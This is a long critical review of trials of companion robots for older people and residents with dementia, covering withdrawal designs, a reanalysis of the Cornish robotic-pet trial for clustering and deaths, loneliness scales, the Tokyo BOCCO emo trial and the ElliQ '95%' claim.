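Researchers can also test a companion's effects by taking it away for a planned period, called a withdrawal phase, to see whether the effects reverse. If they then bring it back, the design is called ABAB, where A is usually a period without the treatment and B a period with it. If users improve each time they have the robot and lose those gains when it is removed, the changes are hard to attribute to something unrelated, such as a mild winter or a new manager.

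The main example in dementia care is a trial of Kabochan, the talking doll, in seven care facilities in Hong Kong. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of a Humanoid Companion Robot on Dementia Symptoms and Caregiver Distress*, randomised 103 residents with dementia, 52 to the doll and 51 to usual care. The trial lasted 32 weeks, in four equal phases. The doll group had a baseline period, then the doll, then no doll, then the doll again. Residents used the doll individually, with no one leading the session. The researchers assessed both groups in week 1 and at the end of every phase.

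Chen and colleagues' main measures were a depression scale and the NPI-Q scores for symptoms and carers' distress. At week 16, after the first eight weeks with the Kabochan doll, the change in carers' distress favoured the doll group (*p* = 0.011). At week 24, after eight weeks without it, symptoms had become more severe in the doll group (*p* = 0.003). The abstract reports no significant differences between the groups on other outcomes and gives no separate result for the doll's return. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the doll was potentially effective at reducing symptoms in the short term.

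Reviews describe the Hong Kong trial very differently. Chan, Ng and Liu (2026), in *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, write that symptoms returned when the doll was withdrawn, and treat this as a sign that it had been helping. But the improvement reported at week 16 was in carers' distress, not in residents' symptoms. Kim and Jeon report a null result on the CMAI-SF, a scale that the trial's abstract does not list among its measures. Their figures match those for PARO versus usual care in the Australian trial to two decimal places, so Kim and Jeon almost certainly attributed them to the wrong study.

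The *p*-value for week 24 also needs checking. For a comparison of two groups of this size, the week 16 test statistic (*F* = 6.72) does give a *p* of 0.011, but the week 24 statistic (*F* = 4.68) would give about 0.03, ten times the printed 0.003. A test across several time points at once could produce 0.003, but it would show only that the groups' scores changed differently over time, not that they differed at week 24. The researchers measured six outcomes at three assessments after the doll arrived, and about one of those 18 comparisons would be significant by chance.

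Even if the result were firm, it would be unclear what the worsening means. The next table shows invented symptom scores for a usual-care group and three possible versions of the doll group. Higher scores are worse.

| Group | Week 8, before the doll | Week 16, with the doll | Week 24, doll removed | Week 32, doll back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual care | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The doll helps while it is there | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
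| The doll does nothing, but losing it hurts | 10 | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| The doll helps, and the benefit lasts | 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A 3-point rise in symptom scores between weeks 16 and 24, after the doll is removed, could mean either that residents lost a benefit or that the removal harmed them. Comparison with the usual-care group can distinguish the two, because residents who only lost a benefit return to that group's level, while residents harmed by the removal end up worse. Chen and colleagues report no significant difference in symptoms at week 16, so their results look somewhat more like harm from the removal than a lost benefit. But with about 50 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest improvement.

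Withdrawing the robot is also a poor test when its benefit continues after it is taken away. In the Norwegian trial, the difference in agitation appeared only three months after the PARO sessions had ended. *Effectiveness of Robot Care Intervention and Maintenance for People with Dementia*, a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, reports an average effect of 0.286 for robot care and 0.279 for maintenance after the care ended. If effects last that well, a withdrawal phase would show no reversal, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the robot had done nothing.

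The problem is worse without a comparison group. Haba, Miyashita and colleagues (2026), in *Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities*, put the robot LOVOT in Japanese care facilities for two weeks, removed it for two, and repeated the cycle. In questionnaires from 49 staff members, neither quality of life nor well-being changed measurably between phases. Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so they could not rule out calendar effects or carryover from an earlier phase. A COVID-19 outbreak also interrupted the study in one unit.

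In *Changes in technology acceptance among older people with dementia* (2020), another paper from the Hong Kong trial, Chen and colleagues found that by week 32 residents with Kabochan considered technology easier to use than residents in usual care did, but their other attitudes to technology had not improved significantly more. Residents who engaged more with the doll did become more favourable to technology, perhaps because those who took to the doll were also the most open to changing their minds. According to the review *The Use of Robotic Technology in the Healthcare of People*, residents mostly cuddled the doll, talked to it and coaxed it to sleep. Figueroa and colleagues point out that the main report of the trial omits the number of dolls and the residents' impressions of the doll. Those impressions would have helped to show whether residents missed it.

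### What people said when their robot left

Some of the Osaka participants could describe losing the robot. *Long-term effect of the absence of a companion robot on older adults* (2023) covers 13 people with an average age of 83, eleven of them women, who lived alone and had RoBoHoN for one to four months. The researchers gave them questionnaires on the day the robot was taken away and again two months later, when they also interviewed the participants and people who knew them well.

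Twelve of the 13 had felt lonely without the robot. The feeling lasted between a day and a week for nine of them, and a month or more for three. After two months, one woman still thought about the robot about seven times a day. A neighbour, expecting her to be lonely, had lent her an animal-shaped thermometer that could say a few phrases. Others were soon occupied by housework, a day centre or an eye problem. All 13 said they were glad to have had the robot.

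Participants rated the statement "I feel lonely" from 1 to 5, and their average rose from 1.77 on the day the robot was removed to 2.77 two months later (*p* = 0.009). That seems to conflict with the interviews, in which most participants said they had stopped missing the robot within a week. Both could be true if the robot had eased loneliness they already felt, which then returned after the distress of losing the robot had passed. But the researchers took no ratings before the robot arrived, so nobody knows whether 2.77 was the participants' usual level or worse. Ratings by relatives and staff rose much less, from 2.53 to 2.80, and the change was not significant.

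The case of one nursing home resident shows how hard it is to tell a lost benefit from a harm. She had screamed daily before she had the robot, and after it was taken away she screamed more often, especially at night. Only then did her caregiver realise that talking to it had kept her calmer. The caregiver still thought that staff should not bring the robot back, because losing it again might be worse.

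The study probably leaves out some of the people who would have most minded losing their robot. Three participants bought a RoBoHoN of their own when the researchers came to collect theirs, and the analysis excluded them because they never had to live without one. Two more withdrew. Distress at losing a companion does not prove that having it was bad, but it is still a downside, and a ten-week trial that ends on the day researchers collect the robots will not measure it.

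Nagata and colleagues recommend that long studies include a plan for replacing or removing the robot. When they replaced one woman's robot with an identical-looking model, she was confused because its count of the days since she and the robot first met had restarted.

A company can alter a commercial companion, sell it to another owner or shut it down, without any researcher to plan for how the change affects users. In November 2025 Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to chatbot characters, ended open-ended chats for users under 18.

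## One trial recalculated: shared homes, deaths and small samples

In the Cornish trial of the Joy for All robotic cat and dog, neuropsychiatric symptoms halved in the homes that received the robots and rose slightly in the homes that did not. Bradwell reports a *p*-value below 0.001 for this difference, the trial's main result. Recalculating it from the published tables gives weaker evidence than that *p*-value suggests.

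The eight homes had 253 residents, of whom 83 joined the part of the trial that measured symptoms. The researchers paired homes with similar numbers of participants, average ages and dementia severity, then randomised one home in each pair to robot animals and the other to usual care. Each of the four robot homes received one cat and one dog, which staff could use as they thought best. Two staff members in each home scored residents on the nursing-home version of the NPI in December 2019 and again in May 2020. By then 20 of the 83 residents had died, and the analysis covers the other 63.

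### From scores to an effect size

In the 37 surviving residents of the control homes, the NPI total rose by an average of 2.76 points, with a standard deviation of 9.43. In the 26 survivors in the robot homes it fell by 9.58, with a standard deviation of 14.06. The difference between the groups is therefore 2.76 + 9.58 = 12.34 points. The pooled standard deviation of the changes is

*S* = √[(36 × 9.43² + 25 × 14.06²) / 61] = 11.55

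and the small-sample factor *J* is 1 − 3/(4 × 63 − 9), or 0.988, so

*g* = 0.988 × 12.34 / 11.55 = 1.05

The usual formula for the standard error of *g* is

√[(*n*₁ + *n*₂) / (*n*₁*n*₂) + *g*² / 2(*n*₁ + *n*₂)]

which gives 0.273. Multiplying by 1.96 and adding and subtracting the result gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.52 to 1.59.

An effect size of 1.05 is large by the conventional labels, and about three times the pooled effect of PARO on agitation that Abbott and colleagues estimated. It is this large partly because the denominator, 11.55, is the spread of residents' *changes*, which is narrower than the spread of their scores. Dividing the same 12.34 points by the spread of scores in December gives about 0.73. Comparing only the May scores and ignoring where each group started gives 0.64. All three are legitimate effect sizes, but a reader comparing 1.05 with a figure from another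 trial needs to know how that figure was calculated.

The mean score in the control homes rose from 16.6 to 19.4, but the median, the score of the middle resident, fell from 16 to 11. In the robot homes the median fell from 15 to 9. The median fell by about the same amount in both groups, so much of the gap between the averages must come from residents with high scores, who got worse in the control homes and better in the robot homes. Because the scores were far from a bell curve, the researchers used the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks residents' changes and ignores how extreme they are. It still found a clear difference, so the result is not due to a few outliers.

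One heading in the paper gives the groups as 26 and 20 residents instead of 37 and 26. This looks like a slip, because the reported changes match the before and after averages for all 63 residents.

### Eight homes or 63 residents

The interval of 0.52 to 1.59 is calculated as if each of the 63 residents were a separate piece of evidence. But residents of one home share a manager, a menu, an activities programme and any outbreak of illness. In this trial, the same two people also scored them. If one of those raters was in a better mood in May than in December, every resident in the home would appear to improve.

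The intracluster correlation (ICC) measures how alike members of a group are. *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation* defines it as

ICC = σ²_b / (σ²_b + σ²_w)

where σ²_b is the variance between groups and σ²_w is the variance within them. An ICC of 0 means that residents of the same home are no more alike than residents of different homes, and an ICC of 1 means that they are all identical.

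The correlation makes averages less precise. If *m* residents each have a variance of σ², and any two of them have a covariance of ICC × σ², the variance of their average is

(σ² / *m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC]

The first part is the variance for independent people, and the part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates that variance. With eight homes and 63 residents, *m* is about 7.9. At an ICC of 0.1 the design effect is 1 + 6.9 × 0.1 = 1.69, so the 63 residents provide as much information as 37 independent people. If the ICC were 1, they would provide as much as eight independent people.

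*Including variants on randomized trials* (Higgins, Eldridge and Li, 2024) explains that a trial whose analysis ignored clustering can be corrected simply by multiplying the standard error by the square root of the design effect. A second, less well-known correction is for trials with few homes. These give a poor estimate of how much homes vary, so multiplying the standard error by 1.96 makes the 95% confidence interval too narrow. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2023) recommends such a correction for trials with fewer than about 40 clusters. One common version uses 2*K* − 2 degrees of freedom, where *K* is the number of homes in each group. This trial has 6 degrees of freedom, which raises the multiplier to 2.45.

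The table applies both corrections. Bradwell does not report an ICC, so the ICCs in the first column are assumptions. The second column expresses each ICC in NPI points, as the standard deviation of homes' average changes around their group's average.

| Assumed ICC | Spread between homes (points) | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent residents | Interval for *g*, multiplier 1.96 | Interval for *g*, multiplier 2.45 |
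| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 63 | 0.52 to 1.59 | 0.39 to 1.72 |
| 0.05 | 2.6 | 1.34 | 47 | 0.44 to 1.67 | 0.28 to 1.83 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 1.69 | 37 | 0.36 to 1.75 | 0.19 to 1.92 |
| 0.2 | 5.2 | 2.38 | 27 | 0.23 to 1.88 | 0.03 to 2.08 |

At an ICC of 0.2 the interval almost reaches zero. It includes zero (−0.04 to 2.15) if *m* accounts for the uneven number of residents per home (3 to 12), which raises the design effect. The same calculation in NPI points gives the trial a slightly stronger result because it leaves out the uncertainty in *S*. With equal groups and an ICC of 0.2, it gives a difference of 1.2 to 23.5 points.

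Two German trials that used the same nursing-home version of the NPI suggest that an ICC of 0.2 is somewhat high. Donath, Kratzer and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a complex intervention on agitation and aggression*, found 0.15 in 97 shared-housing groups of about ten residents each. *Non-pharmacological, psychosocial MAKS-s intervention for people with severe dementia in nursing homes* reports 0.08 for 26 nursing homes with room for about 106 residents on average. According to Higgins and colleagues, naturally larger clusters tend to have smaller ICCs. The Cornish homes had 16 to 38 residents, so their ICC may lie between these two values. An ICC of 0.08 gives an interval of 0.22 to 1.89, and 0.15 gives 0.10 to 2.01, so the corrected interval probably still excludes zero, though its lower limit is close to it. However, both ICCs are for scores, and Bradwell analysed changes in scores,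 which may be more or less alike within a home.

Pairing the homes creates a further difficulty. If the animals did nothing, each home's results would have been the same whichever way the randomisation fell. Four pairs could have been randomised in 2⁴ = 16 ways. Even if the actual result were the most extreme of the 16, its mirror image would be equally extreme, so a test based strictly on the randomisation could not give a two-sided *p*-value below 2/16, or 0.125. Without pairing, eight homes could be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, and the lowest possible value would be 2/70, or 0.029. That is why Hemming and Taljaard give eight clusters as the theoretical minimum for a significant result, though they add that larger numbers are much more likely to give useful answers.

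The table ignores the pairing of homes, which is defensible. *When should matching be used in the design of cluster randomised trials?* found that with four weakly matched pairs, an unmatched analysis is more precise than a matched one. A matched analysis would have only three degrees of freedom, so its interval would use a multiplier of 3.18. Unless the pairing removed some of the variation between homes, that interval would reach zero at an ICC of about 0.07.

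Bradwell followed the reporting guideline for cluster-randomised trials, but tested the 63 changes as if the researchers had randomised 63 people individually. Higgins and colleagues call this a unit-of-analysis error and note that many older cluster trials contain it. The US health research agency NIH warns that such an analysis inflates the rate of false positives, "often badly". The error also gives the trial too much weight when reviewers pool it with others. At an ICC of 0.1, the *p*-value for the NPI total would be about 0.02 instead of below 0.001.

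The researchers had good reasons for randomising homes, since giving an animal to one resident but not her neighbour would be hard to manage and, in Bradwell's view, unethical. Other teams have allowed for the smaller effective sample in this design by claiming less. Cui, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Doll therapy in residential dementia care in China*, plan to give lifelike dolls to residents in three of six nursing homes, with 142 participants in all. They calculate that these participants would provide as much information as about 66 independent people at an ICC of 0.05 and 43 at 0.1, and they call the study a pilot that cannot support firm conclusions about clinical effects.

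### The residents who died

In the robot homes, 15 of the 41 recruited residents died before the second assessment (37%), compared with 5 of 42 in the control homes (12%). If residents were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large only once or twice in a hundred trials. But the deaths were concentrated in a few homes. Six of nine participants died in one robot home and five of nine in another, while nobody died in one control home. Both of the badly affected robot homes provided nursing care, and their participants had the most severe dementia of the four. Correcting for shared homes therefore weakens the evidence of harm as well as the evidence of benefit.

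Bradwell noticed the imbalance, analysed the deaths in more detail and asked the homes about them. The homes' answers suggested that the deaths were unrelated to the animals. The researchers had also given the homes a cleaning protocol. Bradwell still advises homes to assess the risk of infection from a shared toy, which is sensible because a trial with eight homes could not detect a modest increase in deaths.

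The deaths also affect the estimate of benefit. The paper describes its analysis as intention-to-treat, which normally means that researchers analyse everyone in the group to which they were randomised, whatever happened afterwards. This keeps the two groups as alike as randomisation made them. Here the analysis covers only the 63 survivors, according to a footnote to the tables. It does include residents in the robot homes who never touched an animal, as intention-to-treat requires, but it cannot include the 15 who died.

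The trial measures each survivor's change from their own starting point, so removing the residents who died does not automatically lower the robot group's scores. It could still bias the comparison, because those residents might have changed differently from the survivors. People in their last months often become more confused, anxious or withdrawn, and three times as many of them are missing from the robot homes. The survivors of the two groups did not differ significantly in age or dementia severity, which is reassuring, but the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

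As a rough calculation, suppose that every resident who died had been assessed just beforehand and had worsened by *x* points. The average change in the robot homes would be (26 × −9.58 + 15*x*) / 41, and in the control homes (37 × 2.76 + 5*x*) / 42. If *x* is 0, the difference between the groups shrinks from 12.3 points to 8.5. If *x* is 10, it shrinks to 6.0. The difference disappears only if those residents had worsened by about 34 points each, which is hard to believe when the average total was below 20. Selective survival could explain about half of the effect but probably not all of it.

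Donath and colleagues, whose trial also ran through the pandemic, handled missing data more formally. They lost 105 of 341 participants by six months and used a statistical model to predict the missing scores from the other data. This keeps everyone in the analysis, but the predicted score for a resident who has died describes a state that never existed. Neither method is fully satisfactory, and reporting the results under several assumptions about the missing data would have been the best protection.

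The deaths also left only 3 and 4 residents in the analysis from the two worst-affected robot homes, compared with 10 and 9 from the other two. Nearly three-quarters of the robot group therefore came from two homes, where four staff members were responsible for scoring the residents.

### Spring 2020

The second assessment took place in May 2020, early in the pandemic. The researchers had planned a stepped-wedge trial, in which all homes start without the robots and then receive them in random order. Lockdowns, staff workloads and deaths made this impossible, so they instead compared four homes that had the robots with four that did not.

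Both groups went through the lockdown, and with many homes its effects would have roughly evened out between them. With only eight, an outbreak or staff shortage in one home can shift a whole group's average. The lockdown may also have made the robot animals more useful. Symptoms rose on average in the control homes, and a robot cat may have been a better substitute for company in May 2020 than it would be in an ordinary spring. That benefit would be real, but a home that buys the animals today might see less of it.

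Bradwell reports that the pandemic affected the measurements too. The two staff members in each home were supposed to complete the scales together but could not at four months. Too few residents answered the loneliness questions for an analysis, and the researchers had to give up collecting medication records.

Staff also knew which homes had the animals, and Bradwell acknowledges that this alone might account for the improvement. Slightly lenient ratings can change the NPI total more than the CMAI-SF total, because the NPI multiplies each symptom's frequency by its severity. Suppose a carer rates a resident's anxiety, apathy and depression as frequent and moderate in December (3 × 2 each), then as occasional and mild in May (2 × 1 each). The total falls by 12 points, almost the whole difference between the groups.

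Some evidence counts against this explanation. The same staff filled in two other scales, for challenging behaviour and for communication, and neither differed significantly between the groups. If staff had generally wanted to make the animals look good, those scores should have been affected too. However, the challenging behaviour scale overlaps with agitation and irritability on the NPI, so a real improvement of this size might also have appeared there.

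### Twelve symptoms and a borrowed threshold

The researchers named the NPI total as their primary outcome and registered the trial before it began, so they did not pick the main result afterwards. They then tested each of the 12 symptoms on the scale separately. Five differed significantly between the groups: anxiety (*p* = 0.001), apathy (0.009), depression (0.01), elation (0.02) and delusions (0.03). Agitation fell by 2.4 points in the robot homes and by 1.0 in the control homes, but the difference was not significant (0.22).

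If the animals had no effect and the symptoms were independent, 12 tests would produce at least one false positive 46% of the time, since 1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual threshold by the number of tests, and only anxiety passes the resulting threshold of 0.05/12 = 0.004. Donath and colleagues used a less strict method, Benjamini-Hochberg, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Under this method, anxiety, apathy and depression remain significant among the Cornish symptoms.

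Both corrections assume that the original *p*-values are right, but those values also ignore the clustering. At an ICC of 0.1, the value for anxiety would rise from 0.001 to roughly 0.04, and the trial's secondary finding that symptoms disrupted staff's work less (*p* = 0.03) would no longer be significant. Bradwell cautions that researchers have mainly validated the NPI as a total, and that its separate parts need more testing. The table of symptoms also probably contains a copying error. It lists the control group's starting score for elation as 2.30, the same as for anxiety, but the reported change and the total both imply about 0.2.

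The sample-size calculation takes its threshold from a different version of the questionnaire. It uses 2.77 points as the smallest difference that matters on the "original NPI", citing Mao, Kuo and colleagues (2015). But their figure, the lower end of a range from 2.77 to 3.18, is for the severity score of the NPI-Q, the short version. *Validation of the NPI-Q, a Brief Clinical Form of the Neuropsychiatric Inventory* describes this score as the sum of severity ratings from 1 to 3 for 12 symptoms, without frequency, so its maximum is 36. Bradwell's total multiplies frequency by severity for ten symptoms and has a maximum of 120. The two versions agree closely about which patients have more symptoms, with a correlation of 0.91 between their totals, but a point on Bradwell's total is a much smaller difference than a point on the NPI-Q.

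The sample-size calculation used the 2.77 points and an estimated standard deviation of 3.31, which gave 25 residents per group before an allowance for dropouts. It made no allowance for clustering. The changes measured in the trial had a standard deviation of 11.55. With that much variation, detecting a difference of 2.77 points would take about 280 residents per group, even if they were all independent.

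The mistake affects the planning more than the result. Scaling the threshold up in proportion to the longer scale gives 2.77 × 120/36, or about 9 points. This conversion is crude, because frequency and severity do not rise in proportion to each other, but the observed difference of 12.3 points still exceeds it. The larger problem is the uncertainty of the estimate. At an ICC of 0.1, the data are compatible with a difference anywhere from 3 to 22 points, so the benefit could be one that few people would notice.

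The trial does support the moderate claim that two inexpensive robotic animals, left in a home for staff to use as they see fit, may reduce residents' symptoms, especially anxiety. Unlike many studies in this field, it had a comparison group, recruited residents before randomising the homes, and tested the animals in conditions close to ordinary use. The animals did not suit everyone. Of the 61 surviving residents with a record of use, 15 never interacted with them, and those 15 had much milder dementia on average than the rest.

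Bradwell also cites a trial of the same products among 160 older hospital patients. Half kept an animal for their stay, and the others had 15-minute visits from a nursing student. Patients with the animals had less delirium, less loneliness and fewer falls. The result is encouraging because the comparison group had some human company, but the trial did not measure anxiety, the symptom for which the Cornish result is strongest.

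## Loneliness scales and programme statistics

Older people who live at home and have no dementia can describe their own lives, so studies with them seldom need nurses' ratings or films. Many of these studies measure loneliness, the feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants. Researchers can measure social isolation by counting the people someone lives with or sees in a week. But they can only learn how lonely someone is by asking, as Bennett (2026) explains in *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness*. In a British study of about 4,500 people who were isolated, lonely or both, only about 9% were both. A robot could therefore make someone less lonely without bringing them more company, or even while they see fewer people.

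### What the scales ask

The most widely used measure is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, now in its third version. It has 20 questions about how often a person has certain feelings, such as lacking companionship or being close to people, and none of them contains the word "lonely". Each answer scores from 1 (never) to 4 (always or often), so totals run from 20 to 80. According to PlainTrial's *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults*, eleven of the questions describe loneliness and nine describe connection, and researchers reverse the scores of those nine. This keeps people who tick the same column throughout from getting extreme totals, so someone who answered "always" to everything would score 53 rather than 80.

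A three-question form covers only how often the person lacks companionship, feels left out and feels isolated. It suits large surveys, but can miss small changes because it is short. The original version offers three answers to each question, which gives totals from 3 to 9, while others offer four, which gives totals from 3 to 12. A person can score 6 by answering "some of the time" to all three questions on the first version, or "rarely" to all three on the second.

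The De Jong Gierveld scale, which Dutch sociologists developed in the 1980s, has 11 statements. Six concern emotional loneliness, the lack of a close companion, and five concern social loneliness, the lack of a wider circle. People answer "yes", "more or less" or "no", and each answer that indicates loneliness adds one point, for a total of 0 to 11. "More or less" always counts as a lonely answer, so a man's score stays the same if he first answers "yes" to missing a close friend and later answers "more or less". Separating the two kinds of loneliness is useful for studying robots, because a robot that greets its user might make up a little for the loss of a husband but not for the lack of a circle of friends.

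Most questions on both scales are about people. One UCLA question is how often you feel there are people you can talk to. A woman who talks to her robot all day may answer "never" because she doesn't count it as a person, while her equally contented neighbour counts the robot and answers "always". Their scores on that question would differ by three points.

Blinding is even harder with a talking robot than with PARO, because no dummy version is likely to fool someone who expects a conversation. A person who was given an expensive robot and liked the technician who installed it may want to say it helped. If she picks an answer one step less lonely on only three of the 20 questions, her total falls by 3 points. Random assignment does not remove this bias, because the people without a robot have no such reason to be grateful and may be disappointed.

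### A randomised trial in Tokyo

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports the clearest test of a talking robot in people's homes. Between February 2023 and June 2024, the researchers recruited people aged 65 or over in and around Tokyo who lived alone, had no certified need for long-term care and scored at least 6 out of 12 on the three-question UCLA loneliness scale. Only three of the 76 candidates scored too low. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the other 73 to have a robot for four weeks and 37 to a comparison group that could borrow one after the study. Two people dropped out of the robot group and three out of the comparison group, leaving 34 in each. Their average age was 82, and 64 of the 68 were women.

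The robot was BOCCO emo, a small humanoid that sits in the home and passes on spoken messages. It delivered programmed greetings, quizzes and reminders to take medicine or eat. When a participant spoke to it, a trained human operator received the message, wrote a sympathetic reply and had the robot speak it. Operators worked in shifts around the clock, and relatives could send messages from a phone. Participants averaged 5.5 exchanges a day, though some had one and others had 18.

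Participants filled in the 20-question UCLA scale and several other questionnaires at the start and end. The table gives the averages and the difference between the two groups' changes.

| Measure | Robot | No robot | Difference in change (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loneliness (UCLA, 20 to 80) | 41.2 → 37.4 | 39.3 → 38.9 | −3.1 (−5.9 to −0.4) |
| Well-being (WHO-5, 0 to 25) | 14.5 → 16.6 | 14.6 → 14.9 | 1.9 (0.1 to 3.7) |
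| Depression (CES-D-8, 0 to 24) | 16.6 → 14.6 | 16.6 → 15.9 | −1.3 (−3.3 to 0.7) |
| Contacts with other people per month | 36.6 → 36.8 | 37.3 → 37.4 | 0.1 (−7.6 to 7.8) |

Loneliness was the primary outcome, and it fell significantly more with the robot (*p* = 0.03). Well-being also improved (*p* = 0.04), but it was one of seven secondary outcomes and would not remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The robot did not noticeably change how often people saw or spoke to friends and relatives. This is mildly reassuring about the risk that robots will displace human company, but four weeks is a short time for friendships to lapse, and the confidence interval includes a drop of seven or eight contacts a month.

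The 3.1-point difference is modest, with an effect size of about 0.27 when divided by the spread of scores at the start. Dividing by the much narrower spread of people's changes doubles it to 0.55. Murayama and Takase planned for a difference of 7 points, the figure from the Auckland trial of PARO, but every value in their confidence interval is smaller than that. They suggest that Japanese people may be more inclined to suppress negative feelings, or that robots do more for care-home residents than for people at home. A simpler explanation is that the Auckland estimate was too high. That trial analysed only 17 people in each group, and a trial of that size finds a significant difference only when its estimate happens to be large.

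Staff of SECOM, one of the two companies that provided the messaging service, installed the robots, handed out the questionnaires and later collected both. Murayama and Takase argue that participants completed the forms on their own, that the recruitment flyer did not emphasise loneliness and that they asked everyone to answer honestly. These precautions were sensible, but each participant still knew that the people who lent her the robot would collect her answers.

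The human operators make the result hard to apply to AI companions. Some participants said the conversations felt authentic because people wrote the replies. Murayama and Takase expect their findings to hold for automated robots, since people describe similar experiences with those. But the trial had no group with automated replies, and a lonely older person who can message a sympathetic stranger at any hour has gained some human company, even if a robot speaks the replies. The trial is good evidence for this service but only indirect evidence for a machine that composes its own replies.

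### Lonely people tend to be less lonely later

The comparison group also lets the trial account for regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme scores to score closer to the average next time. A person's answers on any one day reflect both how lonely she usually is and passing circumstances, such as a cold, a quarrel or the anniversary of a death. People who score high enough to enter a loneliness programme are more likely than others to be having a bad month, and many of them will feel better in a few months even without the programme.

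If μ is the average for the whole population, *x* is a person's first score and *r* is the correlation between scores on two occasions, her expected second score is

μ + *r* × (*x* − μ)

Suppose that older people who live alone average 40 on the UCLA scale, with a standard deviation of 10, and that scores a few months apart correlate at 0.7. A programme enrols only those who score 50 or more. If scores follow a bell curve, the people it enrols average about 55.3. A few months later, their expected average is 40 + 0.7 × 15.3, or 50.7. They have improved by 4.6 points without any treatment, and nearly three-quarters of them score lower than before.

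Now suppose the programme gives all of them a robot that lowers loneliness by 3.1 points, as in Tokyo. Their average would fall from 55.3 to 47.6, and in a before-and-after study the robot would appear to lower loneliness by 7.7 points, two and a half times its true effect. The average in a randomised comparison group would fall by 4.6 points without the robot, and subtracting that from 7.7 leaves 3.1.

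In the Tokyo trial, the people without a robot improved by only 0.6 points. The entry threshold excluded so few candidates that it hardly selected for unusually lonely people. The researchers also used one form to admit people and another to measure their starting point. This helps if people complete the forms on different days, because some who joined on a bad day will have recovered by the second form. The robot group started 1.9 points lonelier than the other group by chance, but individual scores were so stable over the four weeks that this difference explains only about 0.3 of the 3.1 points.

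### Studies with a weaker comparison or none

*Older adults using Pleo for two weeks* (Baisch and Kolling, 2026) describes 29 people, some in their own homes and some in nursing homes, who kept a robot dinosaur for two weeks. The study had no comparison group. The researchers measured emotional, social and practical loneliness at the start and end, and participants recorded every day how much they used the robot. Most used it slightly less over time, and changes in use were unrelated to loneliness. The abstract does not report that loneliness fell. Some aspects of acceptance of the robot fell, especially among people with little social support, the group such robots are for.

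Baisch and Kolling suggest that interacting with a robot may make people more aware of being lonely. Another possible explanation is that the people with the least support had the highest hopes. Ratings made before the robot dinosaur has done anything mostly reflect expectations, and high ratings have more room to fall. A comparison group given a different new gadget could help separate the two explanations.

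Other small studies also lacked a control group. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a pilot in which 15 older people became less lonely after repeated meetings with the robot LOVOT, and notes that the lack of a control group limits the conclusions. Bennett describes a study in which 34 people over 50 who lived alone were given Amazon Echo voice assistants. Their loneliness, measured on the UCLA scale, fell slightly over three months, and fell more in those whose device had a screen for video calls. The study had no group without a device, and the larger drop among people with screens may have come from talking to relatives on the calls.

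A Korean study, *Effectiveness of AI Care Robots in Reducing Social Isolation, Loneliness, and Depression* (2026), did have a comparison group. For two months it followed 60 older people who lived alone, 30 with a care robot and 30 without. According to the scoping review, changes in isolation, loneliness and depression all differed significantly between the two groups. In interviews afterwards, participants said the robot kept them company, restored their daily routine and made them feel more capable.

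The review says that the researchers "allocated" people to the groups, which need not mean at random. If a care agency gives the robots to the people who seem to need them most, regression to the mean can produce the same pattern of results. In the invented population from before, if the robot group averaged 55 at the start and the comparison group 45, their expected averages two months later would be 50.5 and 43.5 without any treatment. The robot group would have improved by 3 points more than the comparison group, about the same as the effect in the Tokyo trial.

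### A 95% reduction in loneliness

The best-known figure about companion robots and loneliness comes from a public programme rather than a trial. In May 2022 New York State's Office for the Aging announced that it would give ElliQ, a talking table-top robot, to more than 800 older residents. On 1 August 2023 the Office and the robot's manufacturer, Intuition Robotics, issued a press release titled *NYSOFA's Rollout of AI Companion Robot ElliQ Shows 95% Reduction in Loneliness*. A local news report, *NYS tests AI companionship program for seniors*, repeats the claim in its headline but also says that 95% of participants said ElliQ made them feel less lonely.

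These are very different claims. Suppose 100 users average 50 on the UCLA loneliness scale before they receive a robot. The lowest possible score is 20, so their average can fall by at most 30 points. A 95% reduction in loneliness would be a fall of 28.5 points, to an average of 21.5. The table compares that with two other hypothetical outcomes.

| What happens to the 100 users | Average before | Average after | Users who say they feel less lonely |
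| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loneliness falls by 95% | 50 | 21.5 | 100 |
| 95 users improve by 2 points each, and 5 do not change | 50 | 48.1 | 95 |
| Nobody's score changes, but 95 users speak well of the robot | 50 | 50 | 95 |

In the first case, almost every user gives the least lonely answer to almost every question. In the second, loneliness falls by about 6%. Calculated the same way, the fall attributed to the robot in the Tokyo trial was about 15%.

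The press release also described a pilot that had brought ElliQ to more than 800 New Yorkers, but eight weeks later Fry (2023) reported in Fortune, in *She was overwhelmed with loneliness after losing her husband of 65 years*, that just over 300 people had received one and that the Office planned to deploy 834. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 95% figure came from 107 people in New York who had kept the robot for at least 30 days, so about 102 people reported an improvement.

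Broadbent and colleagues, one of whom is Intuition Robotics' chief executive, also describe a wider survey that overlaps with the New York one. The company approached 278 users in 15 programmes, and 173 answered. The CoBot-I-7 questionnaire asks people to rate the robot's effect on them. When asked whether its presence made them feel less lonely, 80% chose "agree" or "strongly agree". Andruszkiewicz (2023), in the company's blog post *The Results Are In*, gives 95.9% for what appears to be the same 173 people. The higher figure probably includes milder answers. In the published paper, counting users who answered "somewhat better" raises the share whose quality of life had improved from 74% to 90%.

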